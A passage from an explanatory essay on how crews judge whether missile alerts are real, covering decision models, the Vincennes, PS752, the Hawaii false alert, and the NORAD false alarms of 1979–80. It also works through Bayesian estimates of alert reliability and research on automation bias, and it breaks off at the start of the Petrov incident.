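where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 towards 1. With the noise set at 1, and time in arbitrary units, the results are as follows.

| Drift | Boundary distance | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
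| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

Time pressure moves the boundaries closer together. If a crew reduces the distance from 2 to 1, it decides in 60% less time, but its error rate rises from 2% to 12%. That can be sensible if a late answer is useless. Stress may reduce the drift, because people take in less of the evidence or forget part of it. If the drift halves and the boundaries stay at 1, the crew becomes both slower and less accurate. To get back to 88% accuracy, it needs four times as long as it did before the drift halved, and it doesn't have that time. Stress can also move the boundaries inwards, which would explain why the students answered early without a deadline.

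Expecting an attack can also be dangerous when a crew must decide quickly, even if the same expectation would do little harm given time to gather evidence. Suppose that no attack is under way, but the crew expects one and so starts halfway to the "attack" boundary. With a drift of 1 and boundaries at 1, it will wrongly conclude "attack" 36% of the time, compared with 12% without the head start. If the crew has time to gather more evidence, so that the boundaries are at 2, the same head start of 0.5 leads to this error only 5% of the time.

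Researchers developed the model mainly for simple choices that take a second or two, so these figures illustrate a trade-off and do not predict a crew's error rate. In the model, evidence arrives steadily and is equally good throughout, whereas in a real alert satellite data come early and radar confirmation may come minutes later. The person in the model cannot telephone another site, restart a faulty computer or answer "not sure". The basic version also has no fixed deadline and no colleagues, and it treats the two errors as equally serious. Its most important assumption is that the evidence points the right way on average. If a faulty sensor makes the evidence drift towards the wrong answer, spending more time on the same bad data makes people more certain of a mistake, and wrong answers rise from 88% with boundaries at 1 to 98% with boundaries at 2.

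### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is unusually informative because the ship's computers recorded the radar data, so investigators could compare it with what the crew remembered.

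The cruiser's crew had never been in combat before that day. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that the Iranian military also used. One of the cruiser's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other on target, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

Early in the flight, an operator picked up an identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment had probably stayed pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and the label appeared on the large display. One officer stood up and told the captain that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

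The captain knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. In the last 20 to 30 seconds, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information reported that the aircraft was losing height, though it was climbing steadily. The ship's system recorded it at 12,950 feet when the first missile was launched, but several of the crew remembered an altitude between 6,000 and 8,000 feet. The large display could not show altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a small panel of figures. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had one of these panels directly in front of him but relied on the spoken reports.

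A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the petty officer was convinced he was tracking a fighter on an attack run and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". It resembles the head start in the diffusion model. The crew had reasons to expect an attack, including intelligence warnings for the holiday weekend and recent F-14 flights from the same airport.

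The explanation is plausible, but the inquiry didn't prove it. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed. The investigators also thought it entirely possible that the petty officer had read out the range and others had taken it for altitude, or that he had confused the two figures himself. Some of the crew's evidence about what they saw before firing may also come from what they saw afterwards. One crew member could not get an altitude of 7,800 feet out of his mind, but the recordings show the airliner at that height only after the missile struck, as it fell.

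Senior officers also disagreed about whether the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this one report was unlikely to have decided the matter, given the fighting, the unanswered radio warnings and the lack of time. Crowe was not a neutral judge, because he had first told the public that the airliner was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry concluded that if the captain had relied only on the ship's system, he might not have fired.

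The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away because the ship had detected no fighter radar. He wanted more evidence, but the evidence that reached him was wrong. Meanwhile, the captain of the nearby frigate *Sides*, which was not fighting the gunboats, had the same aircraft on radar and judged that it was no threat.

### Flight PS752

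In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by American forces, then waited for the United States to strike back. About four hours later, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

Unlike the *Vincennes*, the unit was probably working with wrong data. Iran reported that its crew had failed to align the system correctly after moving it. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) puts the error at 105 degrees, while Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* gives 107, from Iran's initial report. The airliner was coming from Tehran's airport to the south-east, but to the operator it would have seemed to approach from the south-west, the direction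 of Iraq. To correct this, he needed information from another source, not more time at the same screen.

Iranian procedure required the operator to contact a coordination centre to identify a target and get permission to fire. According to Iran, he couldn't get through and fired without permission. The Canadian investigators knew of nothing that contradicted this account, and thought an overloaded communications system was a plausible cause of the failed contact. Ahram Online's *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* reports that Iran attributed the shootdown to the operator's mistake.

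The Government of Canada rejects that as a full explanation. Nine flights had left the same airport earlier that day, and the unit had probably been operating for six hours. If it was misaligned throughout, earlier airliners would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction, and his superiors should have noticed. Iran had also kept the airspace open. Both governments have a stake in the explanation, since Canada lost 55 citizens in the shootdown and Iran had reason to blame a junior soldier. Canada also had no access to the operator or the site.

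There is no public evidence of the operator's mental state, although the case is often used as an example of panic. It is stronger evidence about the system around him. He expected an attack, was shown a misleading display, and then had no working link to anyone who could correct it.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

On 13 January 2018 the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took two minutes to send the alert and 38 minutes to correct it. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the preliminary findings of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the American alert systems.

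At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded message to three warning officers. The message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill". Two officers understood that it was an exercise. The third, who sat at the alert terminal, reported hearing "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 this officer chose the template for a real alert from a menu and clicked "yes" at the confirmation prompt. The software showed the same prompt for tests and real alerts, and nobody else had to approve the message.

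The officer's error looks like narrowed attention, in which one frightening sentence kept the officer from taking in the rest, but the officer could equally have misheard. The officer refused to speak to the investigators, who had only a written statement that the agency passed on. They could not rule out that the officer had known it was a drill and clicked the wrong item. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*, the Commission later accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real.

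The agency acted quickly after it discovered the mistake, telling the governor within two minutes of the alert and the military within three. By 8:12 it had stopped the alert from being repeated, but that did not remove the message from people's phones or tell them that they were safe. Staff rang broadcasters and county agencies while calls from the public clogged their lines. They posted a correction on social media at 8:20, and the governor, who did not know his Twitter password, shared it at 8:24. Staff did not meet to discuss a correction through the alert system itself until 8:27. They worked out which category of message the rules allowed, called the federal emergency agency, wrote the text and sent it at 8:45.

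The agency had refined and practised its missile drill for months but had never planned for a false alert. Its staff could therefore send a warning by routine, but had to work out how to withdraw it. The correction took 38 minutes, longer than the half-hour flight of a land-based missile. Afterwards the agency adopted two measures that do not depend on anyone staying calm. It prepared a correction template and required two officers to validate every alert.

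### What experts recognise

The psychologist Gary Klein takes a more favourable view of fast decisions. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. In about four-fifths of the decisions they studied, the commanders had not compared options. They recognised the situation as a familiar kind, thought of a response that had worked before, imagined how it would unfold, and acted unless they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

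If Klein is right, the student experiment is a poor guide to how professionals decide. Skipping half of the options is careless in a student, but an expert may stop at the first one because it is good. The interviews have weaknesses too, since people cannot always report how they decided, and commanders may remember their successes as more orderly than they were.

Klein also studied a naval case that went well. During the 1991 Gulf War, an officer on the British destroyer *Gloucester* had very little time to decide whether a radar contact was an American aircraft or an Iraqi missile. He felt sure it was a missile and had it shot down. He was right, but he could not explain how he knew. Klein's team concluded that the contact had first appeared farther from the coast than the aircraft he usually watched, as a low-flying missile would.

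That officer had watched friendly aircraft return along the same route many times. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting this kind of intuition. The situation must contain regular clues to what is happening, and the person must have practised for a long time with prompt feedback. People can feel equally sure when neither condition holds, so confidence is not enough reason to trust an intuition.

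Missile-warning crews can usually learn what each routine launch was, so they should become good at recognising test flights, satellite launches and familiar faults. They know what an attack looks like only from simulations, whose designers have never seen one either. An experienced crew can therefore say with some authority that an event looks like a known harmless one. When an event looks unfamiliar, the crew cannot tell from experience whether the cause is an attack or a new kind of fault.

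A mistaken recognition can feel just like a correct one. The *Vincennes* crew matched an airliner to a pattern they had good reason to know, a fighter coming to support gunboats. In Klein's account, experts are supposed to catch such mistakes by noticing details that do not fit. The airliner was climbing, which did not fit the pattern, but people on the *Vincennes* misreported its altitude.

### Training for stress

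The inquiry into the *Vincennes* recommended a study of stress on modern warships, and Crist wanted battle simulations to include overload. The Navy responded with Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, a research programme that ran through most of the 1990s. Its researchers studied teams in simulated ship command centres, where contacts were ambiguous and several things happened at once.

Some of the programme's remedies changed the equipment. A prototype display showed how a contact's altitude and speed had changed over time, so an officer could see a climb without remembering a series of numbers. It also listed the evidence for and against each explanation of what the contact was. Other remedies changed how teams worked. Researchers trained members to pass on important information before anyone asked for it, and trained leaders to give short summaries of the situation and to review mistakes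 openly after each exercise. Teams with this training did better in simulations, but the experiments were small and nobody could test the teams in a real battle.

The programme also developed stress-exposure training, which has three stages. People first learn what stress is likely to do to them. Then, without much pressure, they practise the skills they will need, such as controlling their breathing or working through a checklist. Finally, they use those skills while instructors gradually add noise, time pressure and extra tasks. The order matters because people who face full stress before they have learned the skill may only practise doing it badly.

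In 1996 Teri Saunders, James Driskell and colleagues pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation training, the older method on which stress-exposure training builds. The training reduced people's anxiety about performing, with a correlation of about 0.51 between training and outcome. It also improved their performance, with a correlation of about 0.30, equivalent to a useful gain of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. Because the training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance, a commander should not judge it by how confident the crew seems. Many of the trainees were students who were anxious about exams or speeches, and several of the researchers worked on the Navy programme.

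In a later experiment by Driskell and colleagues, the benefits of training carried over to a kind of stress and a task that people had not trained on. That is encouraging for missile crews, who can only train in drills, but an apparent nuclear attack differs from a drill much more than one laboratory stressor differs from another.

Realistic drills prepare people for surprise, but they also carry a risk. The Hawaiian supervisor held the drill at the change of shift because it would be harder to respond then. The investigators found that other agencies usually scheduled their drills in advance, and thought that Hawaii's unusual number of unannounced drills had made an error more likely. This is another reason to practise on a separate simulator.

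## Working out whether the alert is real

On 9 November 1979, data from a test scenario got into the computer behind the live missile-warning display at NORAD's command centre. Crews normally know when an attack is simulated, but these staff did not, and they needed several minutes to establish that nobody had fired any missiles. Seven months later, a faulty chip set off another two serious false alarms. Declassified papers show how people found each error, and counts of such alarms can be used to estimate how likely a new one is to be real.

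### Test data on a live display

According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, and more than 200 seemed to come from submarines. The same picture went automatically to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which at the time ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the picture had all the features of an all-out attack, and that a local glitch seemed unlikely because it appeared at several sites.

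The fullest account is Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Jimmy Carter. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, whom he served as military assistant. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had direct lines from some of the sensors, noticed within a minute that something was wrong. The warning satellites were working normally and had seen no launches, and the radars that should have been tracking submarine missiles had found none. Inconsistencies also appeared at NORAD after about a minute. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which dismissed the attack less than six minutes after the first alarm.

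The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment. Either figure is uncomfortably long compared with the roughly three minutes that Blair's timeline allows a warning crew.

In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear force went on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews were boarding their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the alert and had the commands' records, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

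NORAD never found out exactly what went wrong. In a March 1980 letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that human error, computer error or both could have caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. Afterwards it got a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a study by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

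Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data nevertheless passed as real on 5 and 6 March 1980. On 5 March the computer of a new radar mistook a simulated target for a real one. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. The participants in the second test had known about it for three days and were sharing an open telephone line, so they recognised the mistake immediately.

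### A chip that typed twos

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The table below combines the sequence of events in Hart and Goldwater with the times in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter.

| Minutes after first false display | What the screens showed | What people did |
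|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, soon 200. Other posts: nothing | SAC rang NORAD, which saw no missiles |
| Under 2 | SAC's display cleared after a brief period | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines, then had them switch off and wait on board |
| 6 | SAC: 2,020 land-based missiles | Crews stayed in their aircraft |
| 12 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | Pentagon duty officer called a missile display conference |
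| Shortly afterwards | 220 land-based missiles, all marked as already landed | Duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference; NORAD stated that there was no attack |
| 32 | | Threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | | SAC ended its alert |

The officers had doubted the display from the start. No sensor had reported a launch, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and the command posts saw different numbers at different times. Hart and Goldwater found that every post had decided within minutes that the data were false, and that the duty officer called the higher conference mainly to make sure everyone knew.

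Convening that conference signalled Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off, and the aircraft left after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. According to a NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), Atlantic Command also wrongly reported signs of missiles. At Andrews Air Force Base, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position before the Pentagon told its crew to stop, according to a fact sheet in the National Security Archive.

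NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. It succeeded on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A software trap installed after the first incident failed to stop the false message. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. The Pentagon called a display conference two minutes after the first false display, and NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data. SAC stood down after 17 minutes.

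Investigators traced both alarms to a 46-cent integrated circuit. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos at random. NORAD's own display took its data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what they were sending to the other posts. This diagnosis was not quite certain, because Brown later told Carter that the suspect circuit had not failed again in tests.

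NORAD's remedies were simple. It stopped using the attack format for line tests, added software to check outgoing messages, and installed a display of what it was transmitting. The command posts also kept a voice line open so they could compare screens.

The most famous story about these alarms may be about the June one. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to 9 November, which fits Gates's explanation that exercise tapes caused the alarm. But the rising numbers look more like those of 3 June, when SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020. Gates had the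 story second-hand and may have merged two events.

### How often serious alerts came

Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences at each level over 18 months.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

They also stated that nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

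Two of the four threat assessment conferences were not caused by NORAD's computers. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the west coast tracked a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit and misidentified it as a submarine-launched missile. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) describes listening to the call at four in the morning. The missile was predicted to land 150 nautical miles off Oregon, and NORAD kept repeating that it had "high confidence in the system". System confidence refers to whether the equipment is working, and a working radar can still track something that isn't a missile. No second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing with no sign of a missile.

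On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from a submarine near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. NORAD's computers project a "fan" of places where a missile might land, and one fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

The GAO counts five threat assessment conferences where Hart and Goldwater count four, because the GAO includes the alarm of 6 June 1980. Four looks right, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, notes that the alarm did not reach this level. The 18 months Hart and Goldwater covered may still have been a quiet period. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes a seven-minute threat assessment call caused by a radar computer's mistake on 21 June 1978, which was already the third such call that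 year.

### How much to believe one

These counts can go into Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives:

P(attack | alert) = p × h / [p × h + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the base rate, the chance of an attack on a given day, h is the system's hit rate, and f is the chance of a serious false alert on a day without an attack. If we count only false alerts serious enough for a threat assessment conference, there were four in 547 days, so f is 4/547, or about 0.0073. We assume h is 1, meaning the system detects every real attack.

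Nobody knows p. For illustration, take 1 in 100,000 on a calm day and 1 in 100 on a day of severe crisis.

Calm: 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.0073) = 0.0014, or 0.14%

Crisis: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0073) = 0.58, or 58%

A million calm days would contain ten attacks and about 7,300 false alerts, so an officer who believed every alert would nearly always be wrong. A million crisis days would contain 10,000 attacks and about 7,200 false alerts. The screens could look identical on both kinds of day, and the alert multiplies the odds of an attack by about 137 on both, but the odds before the alert are roughly a thousand times higher in a crisis.

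The next table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Alert is real, calm | Alert is real, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Four false alerts in 18 months | 0.14% | 58% |
| Five, as the GAO counted | 0.11% | 52% |
| Three in 172 days, as in early 1978 | 0.06% | 37% |
| An attack causes an alert only 90% of the time | 0.12% | 55% |
| False alerts ten times as frequent, or attacks ten times less likely | 0.014% | 12% |
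| Any display conference over a possible threat counts as an alert | 0.004% | 3.6% |

The base rate strongly affects the probability that the alert is real, while the hit rate and the dispute between four and five barely change it. The base rate is also the only figure that doesn't come from any record. A daily chance of attack of 1 in 100 would mean a 13% risk over a two-week crisis. Someone who thinks that daily chance is ten times too high should give the alert a 12% chance of being real.

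The calculation also assumes that false alerts are no more common in a crisis than at other times, which is doubtful. Both sides would be moving forces and perhaps firing test missiles, and nervous officers would convene conferences sooner. If false alerts became ten times as common, 58% would again fall to 12%. The officers on duty could not measure the new rate while the crisis lasted.

No one can calculate the rate of false missile attack conferences in the same way, because there had been none. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a record of zero in 547 days means the true rate could be as high as three in 547 days. At that rate, the first missile attack conference in a severe crisis would have about a 65% chance of being a response to a real attack. A longer record without a false one would raise that figure, but Hart and Goldwater did not say how long the procedure had existed.

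All of these figures describe the moment when someone knows only that a conference has begun. The officers then start looking for more evidence.

### What a second sensor adds

Confirmation from another sensor is the most valuable evidence available, provided that the second sensor does not fail for the same reasons as the first. Suppose that a second sensor would confirm 95% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1% of false alerts. Its confirmation would multiply the odds of an attack by 95. In a crisis, this would raise the probability of an attack from 58% to 99%. In calm times, it would raise the probability from 0.14% to only about 11%, so the alert would probably still be false even though two sensors agreed.

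If the second sensor detects nothing, the probability that the alert is real falls to about 7% in a crisis and to less than 0.01% in calm times. The lack of a second detection revealed the errors of November and June. A 7% chance of nuclear war is still alarming, which is a reason to keep looking and to check whether the second sensor is working. Brown said of the November alert that the satellites and radars had detected nothing and were operating normally.

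The sensors have to work in physically different ways because two of the same kind can share a weakness. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. Another radar of the same design might have picked up the same echoes, but a heat-sensing satellite would not have. Neither kind of sensor helps much in working out where a real missile is going. Satellites and radars could both have confirmed the Soviet launches of March 1980 and the launch of the research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995.

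The reports can also stop being independent after the data leave the sensors. Suppose both reports pass through one computer, and in some share of false alerts the computer itself generates both.

| Share of false alerts in which one fault produces both reports | Attack is real after confirmation, calm | Attack is real after confirmation, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 92% |
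| 50% | 0.3% | 72% |

If half of all false alerts have a cause that affects both sensors, confirmation by the second sensor raises the probability that an alert in a crisis is real only from 58% to 72%. The officers would probably feel much surer than that because they would see two sensors agree.

On 9 November several command posts saw the same attack because they were all looking at the output of one NORAD computer, so their agreement counted as a single piece of evidence. They could discover the error because the satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars, Pave Paws, also sent data directly to all four main posts. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, including the northern radars that would first pick up land-based missiles. On 3 June, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 of those missiles, its officers could check the satellite data directly but had to ask NORAD about the northern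 radars.

In June the computer fault occurred later in the data's path and affected each post differently, so the mismatch between the screens was a clue that the alert was false. NORAD first responded by switching to a backup computer that gave every post the same information. This removed the faulty component, but an error inside the backup would have appeared on every screen, with no mismatch to reveal it.

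Checking whether the data look plausible is less reliable than comparing separate sensors or separate screens. The numbers in June made no sense, but the November data came from a scenario written to resemble an attack. The more realistic an exercise is, the less likely an officer is to recognise it by its pattern.

### Crying wolf

False alarms can also make people respond late, or not at all, to later alarms, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Some loss of belief in the alarms is sensible, as the Bayes calculation shows. But an alarm that is probably false can still deserve a response if missing an attack would be far worse than starting some engines for nothing.

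People do not always reason that way. In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues had students work with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students matched how often they responded to how often the alarms were true, so with the least reliable system they answered roughly a quarter of them. This is a poor strategy when the alarms all look alike, because it is better to answer all of them if a true alarm matters enough and none otherwise. In calm times, a crew that matched its responses this way would act on about one serious missile alert in 730.

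The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested how false alarms and missed failures affect each. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid helped them monitor a system. When the aid missed failures, the students mainly became less willing to rely on its silence. When it gave false alarms, they became less willing both to act on alarms and to rely on silence, and their overall performance suffered more.

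The second effect, distrust of a quiet screen, may help a missile crew notice a dead sensor, but it also uses up attention the crew needs for other things.

Experienced staff may resist the cry-wolf effect better than students. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 collision alerts from live operations at American air traffic control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts, but the researchers found no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, and often they had changed a plane's course before the alert sounded. A missile crew can make a similar check only if it has sensor data that do not come through the alerting computer.

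SAC's behaviour in June 1980 neither confirms nor refutes a cry-wolf effect. Its controllers sent the crews to their aircraft on 6 June, just as they had three days earlier, but standing procedure required this whether or not they believed the display. Such a rule keeps people taking minor, reversible steps even as their doubts grow. The commanders later made the criterion stricter by requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. This check could delay bomber crews in a real attack.

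Brown told Carter in June that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, had written the previous November that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him.

### Evidence of safety or luck

Brown found the events of November reassuring because, he wrote, people at every level had shown good judgement and the system corrected errors before they could become dangerous. Brzezinski's summary for Carter used the word "vindicated". Hart and Goldwater similarly concluded that in June the electronics had produced false information, but people had evaluated it correctly and the country had in no way been close to nuclear war.

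In June 1980 Brown told Carter that the new failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that he considered the situation very serious, though he still trusted the human safeguards. The GAO wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. UPI (2019) called the November 1979 incident one of the closer calls of the Cold War.

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the fullest case against the reassuring view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The National Security Archive summarises his argument that the same alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. During a test, the sensors would have detected real launches while the computer was reporting false ones. During a crisis, officers would have been more ready to believe the screen and might have launched the bombers. Sagan also argued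 that officials protected their faith in the system by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape instead of the way they had designed it.

Some officials deserve that last criticism, but the investigators deserve it less. The GAO blamed faulty procedures and the lack of checks on outgoing messages. Hart and Goldwater also noticed confusion after the officers had decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of stray data, which nobody had tested.

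Much of the disagreement is about what a close call proves. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz observed in 1991 that a pilot's near miss is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. Organisations tend to remember the second point. There are also too few cases to settle much. If people mishandled one serious alert in ten, they would still handle four in a row correctly about 66% of the time. The 147 display conferences held over possible threats are a larger sample, but most were probably easy to resolve.

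Design, judgement and luck all played a part in these cases. The November error came to light within minutes because engineers had given the command posts direct lines from separate sensors for this purpose. It was lucky, though, that no real launch or acute crisis coincided with it. In October 1979 the Pentagon duty officer showed good judgement but did not follow the rules. Odom wrote that the officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at once. The officer considered this but held off while the second radar detected nothing. That was sensible, but an officer who followed the rule would have spent the last four or five minutes briefing senior people on a piece of space debris.

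Hart and Goldwater's verdict also left out how the Soviet Union might respond. When American crews start their engines, Soviet officers may see the preparations and raise their own alert. Journalists asked the Pentagon about this in 1980, and an official replied only that he hoped the Soviet system had safeguards as good as the American ones. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had already written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". His concern was reasonable, although he also had an interest in embarrassing Washington, which was trying to place new missiles in Europe.

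The public still cannot read the revised procedures in full. In January 2025 a government appeals panel released more of the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a memo on the changes made in June 1980. It describes a conference call in which the Pentagon told the commands what to do when missile warnings appeared, but censors removed the instructions.

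## Deciding how far to trust the machine

A crew that has compared screens and called other sites may still have to say how far it trusts the computer before all the evidence is in. Automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, could lead the crew to confirm a false alert. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice although it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. This could lead the crew to dismiss a real attack.

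### Two opposite errors

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides automation bias into errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because no alert appeared. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both in a 1999 experiment. Students flew a simple flight simulation, some with gauges alone and some with a computer aid as well. The gauges were always correct. When the aid gave no alert for an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

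Professionals make the same errors. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false engine-fire warning in a simulator while the other engine indicators stayed normal. Nearly all shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. A warning crew could therefore believe it had checked an alert against other evidence when it had not.

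In the best-known work on algorithm aversion, from 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people make forecasts with the help of a statistical model. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a person. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a military example, saying that the crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's system. The official inquiry describes a different failure, in which the crew misreported correct altitude data.

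Whether someone is biased depends on how good the machine is. Suppose a machine and a person each have to choose between two equally likely answers, and their errors are independent. When they disagree,

odds that the machine is right = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − q) / q]

where r is the machine's accuracy and q is the person's. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person 90%, the odds are 11 to 1 in the machine's favour. The person should give way, and will occasionally follow a wrong answer without having been unreasonable. If the machine is right only 80% of the time, the person is more than twice as likely to be right and should hold firm.

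### Why a reliable machine is hard to doubt

People have good reason to defer more to a machine that has been reliable, but they also stop checking it. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had students steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. The students noticed about 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, also found that people made more errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

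The students caught nearly all the failures when their only job was watching the engines. Complacency therefore seems to come partly from having other tasks, and a crew has several during an alert.

A good record can also mislead people about which accuracy matters. Suppose a warning system classifies 10,000 harmless events correctly over several years and wrongly reports an attack four times. Its overall accuracy is 99.96%, yet every attack it reported was false. A crew that has watched the computer correctly identify test flights and satellite launches has good reason to trust it on those, but can't use that record to estimate r for a report of an attack.

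### The satellite alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the shift. Soviet satellites had reported the launch of an American land-based missile, and soon they reported four more. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), based on an interview with him, the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest" and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false.

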